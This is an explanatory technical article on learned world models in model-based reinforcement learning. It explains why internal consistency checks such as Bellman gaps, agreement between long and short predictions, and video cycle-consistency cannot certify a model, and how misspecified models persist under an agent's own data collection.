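# Detecting misspecified learned world models: why a self-consistent model can be wrong, and which checks against reality catch it

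## What is a learned world model, and what makes one misspecified?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action in a given situation. Engineers usually build one as a neural network and fit it to records of past behaviour. The agent then uses its predictions to choose what to do. World models belong to model-based reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns both a model of its surroundings and how to act for reward. Model-free methods learn how to act from real experience alone. The main advantage of a model is that the agent needs less real experience. A robot can try a thousand grasps in a model using only computing time, whereas every real grasp takes seconds and may break the object.

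The term is now used well beyond that setting. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow sense, in which a world model predicts the consequences of chosen actions, from a broad sense that covers any generator of future states, including video generators. Planning requires a world model in the narrow sense, because an agent can't compare actions using a forecast that ignores which action it takes.

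### States, actions, rewards and the transition model

Suppose a robot carries boxes across a warehouse. At each time step the environment is in some state s, which includes the robot's position, its speed and what it is holding. The robot takes an action a, such as driving forward, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r, a number such as +10 for a delivered box or −1 for each step taken. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. By definition, the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future, so s and a together determine the probability of each possible s′. Many models go wrong because the state they use is missing some of this information.

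The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards with later ones scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. The value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties each value to the values one step later:

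Q(s, a) = expected reward + γ × the average, over next states s′, of the best Q(s′, a′)

That average is weighted by the transition model p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent does not know p, so it has to estimate a substitute, p̂. Any error in p̂ passes into the values.

The agent's log is a list of triples (s, a, s′), and training uses standard statistical fitting to choose the p̂ that maximizes the average of log p̂(s′ | s, a) over these triples. A model that gave probability 0.9 to the observed s′ scores −0.11 on that triple, and one that gave it 0.5 scores −0.69. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop around this step: the agent acts in the environment, adds the results to the log, refits the model, improves the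 policy, and repeats.

This is one-step fitting, in which every training prediction starts from a recorded state rather than the model's own previous output. The usual justification is the simulation lemma, a theorem that limits the difference between a policy's predicted return and its true return. In the version that Wei and colleagues quote, the limit has one term for the model's one-step error on the logged behaviour and another for how far the new policy departs from the policy that produced the log. Both terms are multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so the limit can be large over a long horizon even when the one-step error is small.

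### The parts of a latent world model

A real robot has a camera image, not a tidy list of positions and speeds. Predicting images pixel by pixel is expensive, so many world models work on a latent state z, a compact learned summary of what the agent has observed and done. The best-known design is the recurrent state space model of Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from images. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, list its four parts:

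- an encoder, which computes the current latent state from the previous one, the last action and the new image;
- a transition model, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, with no image to help;
- a reward head, which predicts the reward from the latent state;
- a decoder, which reconstructs the image from the latent state.

Training penalises the model for errors in reconstructing images and rewards, and for any gap between the latent state that the transition model predicted and the one that the encoder computed once the image had arrived. The transition model therefore learns about the world indirectly, because its target is the output of the encoder, which is itself learned. If the encoder drops a detail from the latent state, the transition model cannot predict it.

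Some designs have no decoder and predict only future latent states. *MEND* (2026), which describes a detector of errors in latent predictions, uses a grid of tokens as the latent state, one for each patch of the scene, so users can trace an error to a region of the image. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the policy and the reward as components that use the world model rather than as parts of it.

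The encoder allows the model to run in two ways. In corrected prediction, a new observation arrives after every step, and the encoder revises the latent state before the next prediction. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), the encoder does this by combining the predicted state with the new observation. In free-running prediction, the model receives observations only at the start, and each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. The resulting chain is called a rollout. Free-running prediction is like navigating a ship by speed and heading alone, while corrected prediction is like also taking a satellite fix every minute. An uncharted current of one knot causes little error between fixes, but after a day without fixes, the ship is 24 nautical miles from its estimated position.

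Much of the literature uses "open-loop" and "closed-loop" for related distinctions, but the definitions conflict. Yu and colleagues say a model runs closed-loop when a policy acts on histories the model generated. Berger and colleagues use "closed-loop" to mean that a policy chooses each action based on the current latent state, whether or not real images correct that state. The terms "free-running" and "corrected" avoid this ambiguity.

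### Three uses in control

The oldest use is to update values from simulated steps. In 1990 Sutton introduced Dyna, an architecture that mixes real and hypothetical experience, and Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, gives its inner loop. The agent acts, observes r and s′, stores them in the model, and nudges its value estimate towards what it has just seen:

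Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here β sets the size of the update, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The agent then picks a state and action, takes r and s′ from the model instead of the world, and applies the same update, with no adjustment for their source. On a six-by-nine maze with a reward only at the goal, one of Sutton's Dyna systems took 100 hypothetical steps for each real one and generally found the best route by its fourth trip. Without the hypothetical steps, the agent learned about one more step of the route on each early trip.

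A second use of the model is to plan each action when the agent has to choose it. The agent generates many candidate action sequences, runs each through the model, adds up the predicted rewards, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. Then it observes the result and plans again from there. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Real observations correct the starting point at every step, but each candidate's score still comes from a rollout in which the model's predictions are fed back in as its inputs.

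Dreamer goes further and trains its policy inside the model. Each imagined rollout starts from a latent state that the encoder computed from real images. The policy then chooses actions, the transition model predicts the next latent states, and the reward head predicts the rewards. No real observation enters the rollout after its start. Training adjusts the policy to raise the predicted return. At deployment the policy acts without search, and the model's errors have already affected which actions it learned to choose.

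In each case the agent maximises a predicted quantity, so it may choose a plan because the model overestimates that quantity for the plan. This failure is called model exploitation.

### Four ways for a prediction to be wrong

Wrong predictions in robots tend to look mundane. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) shows a robot that predicted a door would be closed when it was open, acted on the prediction and got stuck. In other cases, a predicted grasp did not happen or an arm met an obstruction absent from the forecast. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a more dangerous case in which the model's internal state loses an obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. By the time the robot reacts, it has too little room to stop.

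One failure of this sort is not enough to identify its cause, and the right remedy depends on the cause. For example, suppose a woman has just started a job across town and is learning how long the drive takes.

After three drives, her estimate is poor because she has too little experience. This is undertraining, and more of the same experience fixes it. For a network, more passes over the data it already has may also fix it.

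The last traffic light before the office is red on four mornings in ten, with no pattern she could observe. The best possible prediction is a 40 per cent chance of red, even on a morning when the light turns out to be green. Statisticians call this irreducible uncertainty aleatoric, and they call uncertainty due to limited data or imperfect learning epistemic. *MEND* handles noise by starting from the set of next states that the true dynamics permit. This set can contain several states for a single action, so one outcome that differs from the prediction doesn't prove the model wrong.

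In spring the city closes a bridge. Her model was right in winter but is now wrong because the environment changed after training. Data from new drives corrects the error, but the old records slow the correction. Sutton tested this kind of change in 1990 by blocking the short path through a maze after 1,000 steps and opening a longer one. Two of his three Dyna systems reliably found the new path after about 800 further steps, but the third obtained almost no further reward.

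Misspecification is an error that more training on the same kind of data does not repair. It comes in two forms. In the first, the model class excludes the truth. Suppose a driver predicts one duration per road, whatever the hour, though traffic depends on the hour. A hundred more drives would sharpen her estimate of the average, but her predictions for eight and ten o'clock would still be wrong because her rule ignores the hour. In the second form, more than one explanation fits the data. Suppose she takes the ring road only on Fridays, and every Friday is slow. "The ring road is slow" and "Fridays are slow" fit her experience equally well, and another year of the same habit would not separate them, though driving the ring road on one Tuesday would.

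The fitting formula shows how these errors relate. With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood that training maximises splits into two parts:

average log p̂ = −(entropy of p) − (divergence of p̂ from p)

The entropy measures the noise, and no model can reduce it. The divergence is zero only if p̂ equals p wherever the data lie. Undertraining leaves the divergence above the lowest level the model class can reach. If the class excludes the truth, that lowest level is itself above zero. Wei and colleagues give this as one reason a model's error may not fall to zero in complex environments, even with infinite data. Both parts are averages over the logged states and actions, so two models that differ only on actions missing from the log get the same score. If the environment changes, p changes too, and the old average no longer measures how well the model fits the current environment.

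Noise and misspecification are easy to confuse, since what counts as noise depends on what the state includes. Suppose the warehouse robot crosses ten floor tiles. On half of all days the floor is wet and the wheels slip on every tile; on the other days they never slip. The model's state records position but not wetness, so one-step fitting settles on a slip probability of one half per tile. Across many days this is perfectly calibrated, because the wheels do slip on each tile half the time, but a rollout of the whole crossing is badly wrong. If the battery has a margin for eight slips, the model puts the chance of nine or more at 11 in 1,024, about 1 per cent, when the true chance is one half. More days of logs would not change the model's estimate. Adding the outcome on the previous tile to the state repairs nearly all of the error, because the outcome on the first tile shows whether the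 floor is wet that day. Chu and colleagues have this kind of repair in mind when they distinguish failures of parameters from failures of a model class that is too narrow, which may need new parts rather than more training.

### Three questions about a model

Anyone can test whether a model is self-consistent without observing a single real outcome, for instance by checking whether the value estimates satisfy the Bellman equation under p̂. The slipping robot's model passes because its probabilities sum to one and exact planning with it yields values that satisfy the equation. Chu and colleagues call rollouts "model-relative" because their reliability depends on the learned transitions, and a rollout can stay coherent while it drifts from the real environment.

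Checking whether a model agrees with the data it has seen requires recorded outcomes to compare with its predictions. This is a harder test, but a system that merely stored its training trajectories could do well on it. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) addresses that possibility with a simulated pendulum that a controller must swing upright. The procedure scores a trained world model and a pure memoriser by how far their predicted paths lie from the true path. If the world model does better, the experimenters alter its latent state directly and check whether its predictions respond as the pendulum itself would.

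A world model used for planning must correctly predict what would happen under actions other than those the usual policy would choose. Yu and colleagues express this requirement in the notation of causal inference. A log shows P(future | history), the futures that followed when the usual policy chose the actions. Planning requires P(future | history, do(actions)), the futures that would follow if something outside that policy set the actions. According to Yu and colleagues, the two coincide if no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome, and if the log covers the actions in question. Logs from fully instrumented simulators and from many tabletop robots can meet these conditions. Models that learn from videos of people generally do not meet them, because another learned component has to guess the actions.

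The commuter's log contains no Tuesday drives on the ring road, so she can't learn from it how slow the road is on Tuesdays, even if she records the day of the week. If she doesn't record it, the day is also a hidden influence on both her route and the traffic. Her rule that the ring road is slow is self-consistent and fits every drive she has made, but following it on a Tuesday may take her the long way round.

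## What do internal consistency checks show, and what can they not show?

Engineers use internal consistency checks because they take little time and effort. The checks need only the model, with no data on real outcomes. A model can generate a thousand warehouse crossings in the time a real robot needs for one, and nobody has to record where the robot ended up.

Most checks compare two quantities that the model produces in different ways and that would agree if the model were right. These may be a value and the rewards that follow it, a long prediction and a chain of short ones, or a generated video and the camera movement it should show. Other internal signals include ensemble disagreement (the spread among the predictions of separately trained models) and the detail an image loses when a model encodes and decodes it.

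### Agreement between a model and its value function

The Bellman equation supplies a simple test. Write v̂(s) for the agent's estimate of its return from state s if it follows its usual policy. Along a rollout, the following should hold on average:

v̂(s) = r̂ + γ v̂(s′)

Here r̂ and s′ are the model's predicted reward and next state. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the model predicts that a robot one step from the delivery point will earn 10 and finish. The value of that position should be 10, and the value one step further back should be 9. If the value function gives 7 for the earlier position, the gap of 2 shows that the model or the value function is wrong, but not which one.

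Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, turned this test into a training objective. They call a model and a value function self-consistent if the equation holds for the agent's policy. Dyna adjusts only the values to fit the model, whereas their method adjusts both by minimising a sum:

total loss = grounded loss on real experience + self-consistency loss on rollouts

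The grounded loss penalises errors against the rewards that the agent received and against value targets built from them. The self-consistency loss adds up the squared gaps along a rollout:

Σ [r̂ + γ v̂(s′) − v̂(s)]²

Training can close these gaps by changing v̂(s), the target r̂ + γ v̂(s′), or both, and the choice affected the results. The "residual" version can change any term, including the predicted reward. The "direct" version holds the target fixed and changes only v̂(s). After the first step, s is itself a predicted state, so the direct update also changes the transition model, but it never changes the reward model. The "reverse" version holds v̂(s) fixed and changes the target.

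Farquhar and colleagues first compared the versions on small random environments, with 30 runs of each. When the task was to evaluate a fixed policy, the direct version learned accurate values faster than Dyna, the residual version was ineffective and the reverse version was harmful. They then added each version to Muesli, an agent whose model predicts rewards, values and policies rather than future images. On five Atari games and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the direct version needed less experience than plain Muesli in all but one environment. The residual version did badly, and the researchers suspect that training found trivial solutions. Across 57 Atari games, the direct version raised the median score modestly.

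In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the initial reward model. As the noise grew, the joint update lost its effectiveness faster than Dyna did. Under Dyna, a bad reward estimate can corrupt only the values. The joint update also carries the error into the transition model, which then damages the values further, so the parts of an agent can come to agree because they share an error.

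### Agreement between long and short predictions

Some models predict several steps ahead directly. If the state contains everything relevant to the future, that prediction should match the result of chaining single-step predictions. Suppose a model gives a gripper a 90 per cent chance of holding on to a box at each step, and a dropped box stays dropped. The chance of still holding it after two steps should be 81 per cent. If the model's direct two-step prediction is 95 per cent, at least one of its predictions is wrong.

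This check can catch the error in the slipping warehouse robot's model. Chaining the model's one-step predictions gives about a 1 per cent chance of nine or more slips, whereas a separate model fitted directly to whole crossings would give 50 per cent. Each model matches its own data perfectly, so the conflict shows that position alone is not an adequate state. But the check depends on fitting the two models separately. If training forced the whole-crossing prediction to match the chained one, the conflict would disappear and the whole-crossing prediction would get worse.

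*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to make its predictions over different time ranges agree. The model predicts where a policy will have taken the agent after a random number of steps. The average number of steps is 1/(1 − γ), or 200 for γ = 0.995. A consistency term compares a long-range prediction with a target that the model assembles from a shorter-range prediction followed by another long-range one. Because this target contains the model's own samples, the model's errors can build up and bias the training. Farebrother and colleagues therefore applied the term to only a quarter of each training batch in maze tasks and an eighth in robot-arm tasks.

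Farebrother and colleagues tested whether the predictions had improved by running the policies in the simulator and measuring the distance between the predicted states and those the agent visited. In the largest maze, with one family of policies, that distance fell from 7.29 to 5.25, or 28 per cent, and fewer predicted paths went through walls. Planning success barely changed, with an average relative gain of 5 per cent. They explain that their planner looked only 50 to 100 steps ahead, where the model was already accurate enough to rank the options. The simulator runs are a grounding check, and they showed an improvement in the predictions that agreement between horizons could not have shown.

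The label "consistency" also covers methods that use real outcomes throughout. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes two of them. PlaNet, a predecessor of Dreamer, trains its multi-step predictions to match the latent states its encoder infers after the observations arrive. EfficientZero, a game-playing agent, aligns its predictions with encodings of the actual future observations. Both methods compare predictions with recorded data, but only after a learned encoder has processed that data.

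### Agreement between a video and the movement it should show

Video models allow a geometric check. If someone asks for a video from a camera that moves one metre forward and turns left, the movement recovered from the generated frames should match that request. This is a cycle-consistency check, since it goes from an action to images and back to an action.

*GrndCtrl* (2025) uses such checks to retrain a video world model for navigation. From one real starting image and one sequence of camera movements, the model generates eight videos. Networks trained beforehand and then frozen score each video, with no real future frame to compare it with. The four scores, which serve as rewards, work as follows:

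- **Translation.** One network estimates how far the camera moved at each step. The reward is minus the average squared error against the requested movement, minus the squared error at the last step.
- **Rotation.** The reward is minus the total angle between the estimated and requested turns.
- **Depth reprojection.** From a pixel's estimated depth and the camera's movement, the procedure calculates where that point should appear in the next frame and at what depth. The reward is the share of pixels whose depth there is within about 1 per cent of the calculated value.
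- **Video quality.** A second network rates how good the images and the motion look.

Training then makes the model more likely to generate the better-scoring videos in each group and less likely to generate the worse ones, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The largest improvements came on mirrored movements, where the model had seen the scene but not that motion through it. The translation error on these movements fell from 13.1 to 4.7 in CityWalk, a set of videos filmed by pedestrians, and from 71.5 to 40.7 in CODa, a campus dataset. For unfamiliar scenes in SCAND, another campus dataset, the results table shows the error rising from 117.0 to 123.4, although the accompanying text reports a 5 per cent reduction.

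These errors are the translation rewards with the sign reversed, so the network that scored the videos in training also measured the improvement. The result shows that the videos follow the requested camera path better by that network's estimate, but not that they contain what a real camera would have recorded. A video that turns a corner into an empty street can have perfect geometry even if a van is parked on the real street. The check also does not test whether a motor command to the wheels would produce the intended movement, because the "action" is the camera movement itself.

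Optimising these scores also made the videos noisier as training went on, because no real frames constrained the pixels. If training continued too long, the noise could exceed what the scoring network could handle, and the videos collapsed into pure noise. In some runs the rewards rose while the model was generating noise, and *GrndCtrl* dealt with this by retraining. A check that works on ordinary videos can stop working on videos from a model trained to satisfy it.

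### Why a pass cannot certify a model

All these checks have a limit that follows from what goes into the calculation:

1. An internal statistic depends on the model and on the inputs that the tester supplies. Nothing that the environment does afterwards enters it.
2. If the same model, with the same inputs, runs in two environments, the statistic has the same value in both.
3. The model may be right about one environment and wrong about the other.
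4. So no value of the statistic can guarantee that the model is right about the environment it is in.

Suppose a company copies the warehouse robot's model to a second building whose floor plan is the mirror image of the first. The Bellman gaps and the match between long and short predictions stay exactly the same, but the left turn that led into the loading bay now leads into a wall. Starting from a real image, as *GrndCtrl* does, narrows the range of possible environments but doesn't remove the problem, because two streets can look alike in the first frame and differ round the corner.

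An internal consistency check can show that a model is wrong, though passing it doesn't show that the model is right. In every environment, probabilities sum to one, so a model whose probabilities don't is wrong. The true values also always satisfy the Bellman equation under the true dynamics, so if a learned model and value function violate it, at least one of them is not exactly right.

A failed check refutes the model only if the equation applies to the case. The chain test also assumes that the state leaves out nothing relevant, so a failure may come from that assumption rather than from how well training fitted either prediction. Every trained network breaks these equations slightly, so testers have to choose how large a gap to tolerate. A gap above that threshold shows that something is inexact, but an inexact model can still choose good actions.

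### How much evidence a pass provides

Internal checks can still give indirect evidence about the environment, through the model's training. The company deliberately took its model to the mirrored building, but a model normally runs where its training data came from. If training on those data usually leaves wrong models inconsistent, passing the check is evidence that the model is right.

The strength of that evidence depends on two rates: how often right models pass and how often wrong models pass. Here "right" means accurate enough for the job. Suppose that before the check an engineer thinks the model is as likely to be right as wrong. If 98 per cent of right models and 70 per cent of wrong models pass, the chance that a passing model is right is

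0.98 / (0.98 + 0.70) = 0.58

so a pass raises her confidence from 50 per cent to 58 per cent. If 95 per cent of right models and only 10 per cent of wrong ones pass, the same calculation gives 90 per cent. These rates are illustrative, but they show that the pass rate of wrong models matters most. The check that right models pass more often provides much weaker evidence.

A failure can be informative even when a pass is not. With pass rates of 98 and 70 per cent, 2 per cent of right models fail and 30 per cent of wrong ones do, so a failure cuts her confidence from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent. A failure on the stricter check cuts it to about 5 per cent, which is nearly the same, although the two checks differ greatly in how much a pass raises her confidence.

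Running more checks helps only if wrong models fail them for different reasons. Each pass at the weak rates multiplies the odds that the model is right by 1.4. Ten independent passes would multiply the odds by about 29, raising the probability that the model is right from 50 per cent to 97 per cent. But if the same wrong models pass all ten checks, because all ten overlook the same missing detail, the probability rises only to 58 per cent, the same as after one pass.

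Training a model to pass a check makes passing it weaker evidence that the model is right. Suppose training for consistency raises the pass rates to 99 per cent for right models and 95 per cent for wrong ones. A pass then raises an engineer's confidence that the model is right from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent. The training may still be worthwhile, as it was for the maze predictions, but engineers need a different test to show that.

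Whether a consistency check catches an error also depends on the kind of error. An undertrained model often contradicts itself because training has not yet made its parts agree, and more training repairs both the contradiction and the error. A misspecified model, such as the slipping robot's, may stop contradicting itself and still be wrong. Observationally equivalent models, which agree on all the data but differ on untried actions, can all be consistent. So the share of wrong models that pass may be low early in training and close to 100 per cent for the errors that remain at the end. Measuring that share requires real outcomes, because they are needed to establish which models are wrong.

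### Two empty models with perfect scores

Consider a world model with no decoder, trained only to predict its own future latent states. Suppose the encoder gives every image the same latent state, c. The transition model learns to predict c, and the squared error is

‖c − c‖² = 0

This holds both one step and a thousand steps ahead. Researchers call the failure "representation collapse". This model receives real images at every step, but they do not help because the encoder discards their content before the comparison.

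Requiring latent states to vary would rule out a constant latent state, but other uninformative solutions remain. An encoder that also receives its previous latent state can count time steps. The count changes at every step and can be predicted perfectly from the previous count, yet it contains no information about the world. An encoder that lists the agent's past actions produces latent states that are just as predictable, and they even respond to each new action.

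A better guard is to train the latent state to predict something the encoder cannot alter, such as the recorded reward or the image's pixels. Suppose the reward is 10 on half of the steps and 0 on the rest. If the latent state is constant, the reward head can do no better than predict 5 every time, with a mean squared error of 25, so the collapse is visible. This guard protects only the information that the chosen target depends on. If a low obstacle has never affected a recorded reward, a model trained to predict only rewards can drop the obstacle from its latent state without predicting the recorded rewards any less accurately.

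The second empty model predicts a reward of zero everywhere, and its value function is zero everywhere. The Bellman gap is then

0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0

whatever the transition model predicts. Farquhar and colleagues name this solution as a danger of the residual version, in which training can close gaps by changing the reward model. Zero isn't special, either. If the model predicts a reward of 1 on every step and γ is 0.9, a value of 10 everywhere also satisfies the equation, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

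Whenever γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, every model has a value function that satisfies the Bellman equation exactly for a given policy. The Bellman check can therefore rule out a mismatched pair of model and value function, but not a model considered alone. The direct version trains the reward model only with the grounded loss, which compares predicted rewards with received ones. This changes which solutions training tends to reach, but the check still accepts the same pairs, including the all-zero pair, whose self-consistency loss is zero. The grounded loss excludes that pair once the agent receives a nonzero reward.

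### A coherence check that found a hidden fault

The best-known success of a coherence check predates the current world models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks that gave good directions had learned the street map of Manhattan. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on the turns of taxi routes between real pickup and drop-off points. Each training sequence listed the origin and destination before the turns, and the network learned to predict the next turn. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

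Close to 100 per cent of the networks' top predictions were legal turns, an almost perfect score on the usual test. Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show how little such a score can mean. The board has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and any column with space is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board's state, plays legally in more than 99 per cent of positions.

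Their alternative compares whole continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination must allow the same onward turns. For the compression test, they took two such routes and sampled 30 continuations in which the network gave every turn a probability above 1 per cent after the first route. The network failed if any of those turns did not also exceed 1 per cent after the second. The distinction test takes routes that end in different states and measures whether the network identifies continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Neither test is enough alone. The random Connect Four player would pass every compression test, because it treats all positions alike, but it would score zero on distinction.

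Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two transformers that other researchers had trained on the board game Othello, one using championship games and the other using artificially generated games. A perfect model scores 1.00 on every test.

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Taxi: shortest paths with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 |
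| Taxi: random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello: championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello: artificial games | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network scored 100 per cent on compression when the test covered only the next turn, but 50 per cent when it covered full continuations.

Forced detours showed that the low scores had practical consequences. At each turn, with a set probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. At a probability of 1 per cent, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99 to 66 per cent, and at 10 per cent it fell to 6 per cent. The two Othello networks had scored about equally on the usual tests, but at a probability of 10 per cent, the championship network completed 1 per cent of games legally and the artificial-game network completed 99 per cent.

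This success is consistent with the argument against certification, because the tests refuted models rather than certifying them. The tests also weren't purely internal, since Vafa and colleagues needed the true map to know which routes ended at the same intersection. An engineer whose robot is exploring an unmapped building doesn't have that information.

Later work raised the scores by changing the training objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next latent state as well as the next turn, and reports a compression score of 0.71 on the random-walk data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) finds that training a network to predict several turns at once improves compression but slightly lowers distinction precision. Adding another term to the training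 objective improves compression further without lowering distinction precision.

A network that fails a consistency check may still contain a good map. Vafa and colleagues concluded from the failed checks that even the random-walk network was far from having the true map, but Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside that network. From its activations they could identify the current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of the intersections they tested. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network usually chose the correct move from the new position.

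Beckmann and colleagues then looked at 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the activations at the end of both routes pointed to the correct shared intersection. The failures arose later, on long and unusual rides, when the signal for the current position weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Moving the destination further away, with the opening routes unchanged, cut the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. When they strengthened the correct position signal throughout the ride, the score on the standard test rose from 0.524 to 0.691.

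In the networks trained on shortest paths, only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections met the same accuracy standard in their activations, so their low scores did go with a poor internal map. Failing the coherence check correctly showed that all these networks made wrong predictions on some routes, but it could not distinguish a network without a map from one that had a map but lost track of its position. These faults may need different remedies: the shortest-path networks needed more varied routes to learn the streets at all, whereas Beckmann and colleagues suggest training the random-walk network on the long, distant rides where it loses its position.

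## Why can an agent's own experience leave a wrong model standing?

An agent that keeps acting and retraining can compare its predictions with real outcomes, which internal checks cannot do. It often finds its errors this way, but training can also settle permanently on a wrong model. The model class may contain no correct model, the agent's policy may keep it away from the evidence that would reveal the error, or the log may not be enough to determine what effects the actions themselves had.

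### The closest wrong model

Suppose an agent has to choose between two models and both are wrong. By Bayes' rule, each new observation multiplies the odds of model 1 against model 2 by the ratio of the probabilities that the two models gave it. Let K₁ and K₂ be the divergence of each model from the true dynamics, averaged over the states and actions in the data. After t observations, the odds are roughly

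prior odds × exp[t (K₂ − K₁)]

If K₁ is 0.10 and K₂ is 0.11, a thousand observations favour model 1 by about 22,000 to one, although model 1 is no closer to the truth than it was at the start. In general, as data accumulate, belief concentrates on the models in the class with the smallest divergence, even if that divergence is well above zero. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, trace this result to a 1966 paper by the statistician Berk. Maximum-likelihood training tends towards the same models because it minimises the same average.

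If two wrong models are equally close to the truth, an agent can become nearly certain of one and later nearly certain of the other. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of someone who tosses a fair coin but thinks it lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of "three quarters" by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. A gap of 10 between heads and tails is ordinary in 100 tosses, and it gives odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to one, for whichever model is ahead. Later tosses can put the other model ahead, and the belief never converges.

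The divergence is an average over the data, so the data determine which wrong model is closest. Suppose a warehouse robot needs 1 metre to stop from 1 metre per second and 4 metres from 2 metres per second, since stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Its model class allows only straight lines of the form distance = θ × speed. If the measurement noise is normally distributed with the same variance at all speeds, maximum likelihood is the same as least squares, and the best θ is the sum of speed × distance divided by the sum of speed².

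| Speeds in the log | Fitted θ | Predicted stop from 1 m/s | Predicted stop from 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1 m/s | 1.0 | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 90% at 1 m/s, 10% at 2 m/s | 1.3 | 1.3 m | 2.6 m |
| Half at each | 1.8 | 1.8 m | 3.6 m |
| All at 2 m/s | 2.0 | 2.0 m | 4.0 m |
| True distances | | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |

No value of θ is right at both speeds, so fitting the model to mixed logs leaves errors that someone could notice. A log with only one speed still gives a perfect fit, so the slow robot's data contain no sign that the model's prediction for 2 metres per second is half the true distance.

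A class can therefore be badly wrong overall and harmless for a given policy. Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, call misspecification "locally bounded" if the error is small on average over the states and actions that a policy reaches, however large it is elsewhere. For a model-based algorithm designed with this in mind, they prove that the total shortfall from the best policy after K episodes grows, apart from factors for the horizon and the complexity of the class, no faster than

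√K + Kζ

where ζ is the local bound on the error. Without misspecification the shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. With it, a loss in proportion to ζ can remain in every episode, however long training lasts. The guarantee still needs the error to be small wherever the relevant policies go, and an agent with a single habitual policy has no data on most of those places.

### The policy chooses the data

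The agent's model influences its policy, and the policy determines which transitions enter the log. Sutton's changing mazes show that this loop affects two kinds of error differently. Sutton compared three Dyna systems, each taking ten hypothetical steps for every real one. Dyna-AHC kept its policy separate from its value estimates. Dyna-Q− stored Q values and always took the action with the highest value. Dyna-Q+ added an exploration bonus to Dyna-Q−.

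In the blocking maze, a longer path replaced the short one, but each system's model still contained the short path. A Dyna-Q agent following its model walked to the former gap and was blocked. It updated the model's entry for that move, planning lowered the values of the states leading up to it, and the agent tried other routes. Both Dyna-Q systems recovered this way, but Dyna-AHC did not, so encountering evidence against a model does not guarantee recovery.

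In the shortcut maze, only a long path was open for the first 3,000 steps. Sutton then opened a shorter one and left the long one open, and only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a course handout, reprints Sutton and Barto's textbook account of a later version of this experiment, in which more planning made the ordinary Dyna-Q agent less likely to discover the shortcut. When the model shows the shortcut as blocked, planning teaches the agent to turn back from every nearby state, which removes the aimless wandering that might have led it through the gap.

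Some arithmetic shows why ordinary experience never corrects this error. Take a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 on reaching the goal. A known route takes 16 steps, so its value at the start is

0.95¹⁵ = 0.46

A second route takes 10 steps and is worth 0.95⁹ = 0.63, 36 per cent more than the 16-step route. It passes through a gate five steps down a side corridor. The gate was shut when the agent last tried it. It has since opened, but the model still represents it as shut, so the agent takes the longer route. The model correctly predicts the next position and the reward at each step, and the return from the start is 0.46, as predicted. The values satisfy the Bellman equation, the surprise is zero, and every trip adds more data that agree with the model.

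Random moves help little. Suppose the agent picks one of four moves at random on a tenth of its steps. The chance of any particular unplanned move on a given step is then 1 in 40. To get through the gate, the agent needs six unplanned moves, five along the corridor and one at the gate. The chance of making all six in a row is about 1 in 4 billion.

Now suppose the gate is shut but the model represents it as open. The agent expects 0.63 and sets off down the corridor. On the sixth step, the model predicts that the agent will move, but it stays where it is. This mismatch exposes the error after a single wasted trip of 11 steps, including the walk back.

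When a learned model makes an option look better than it is, the agent tries the option and collects evidence of the error. It avoids options that look worse than they are, so those pessimistic errors can persist. After long experience, the remaining errors about neglected options will therefore tend to be pessimistic. The agent corrects optimistic errors only if it keeps updating its model from real steps. An agent that plans from a fixed log cannot learn from trying an option that turns out worse than predicted.

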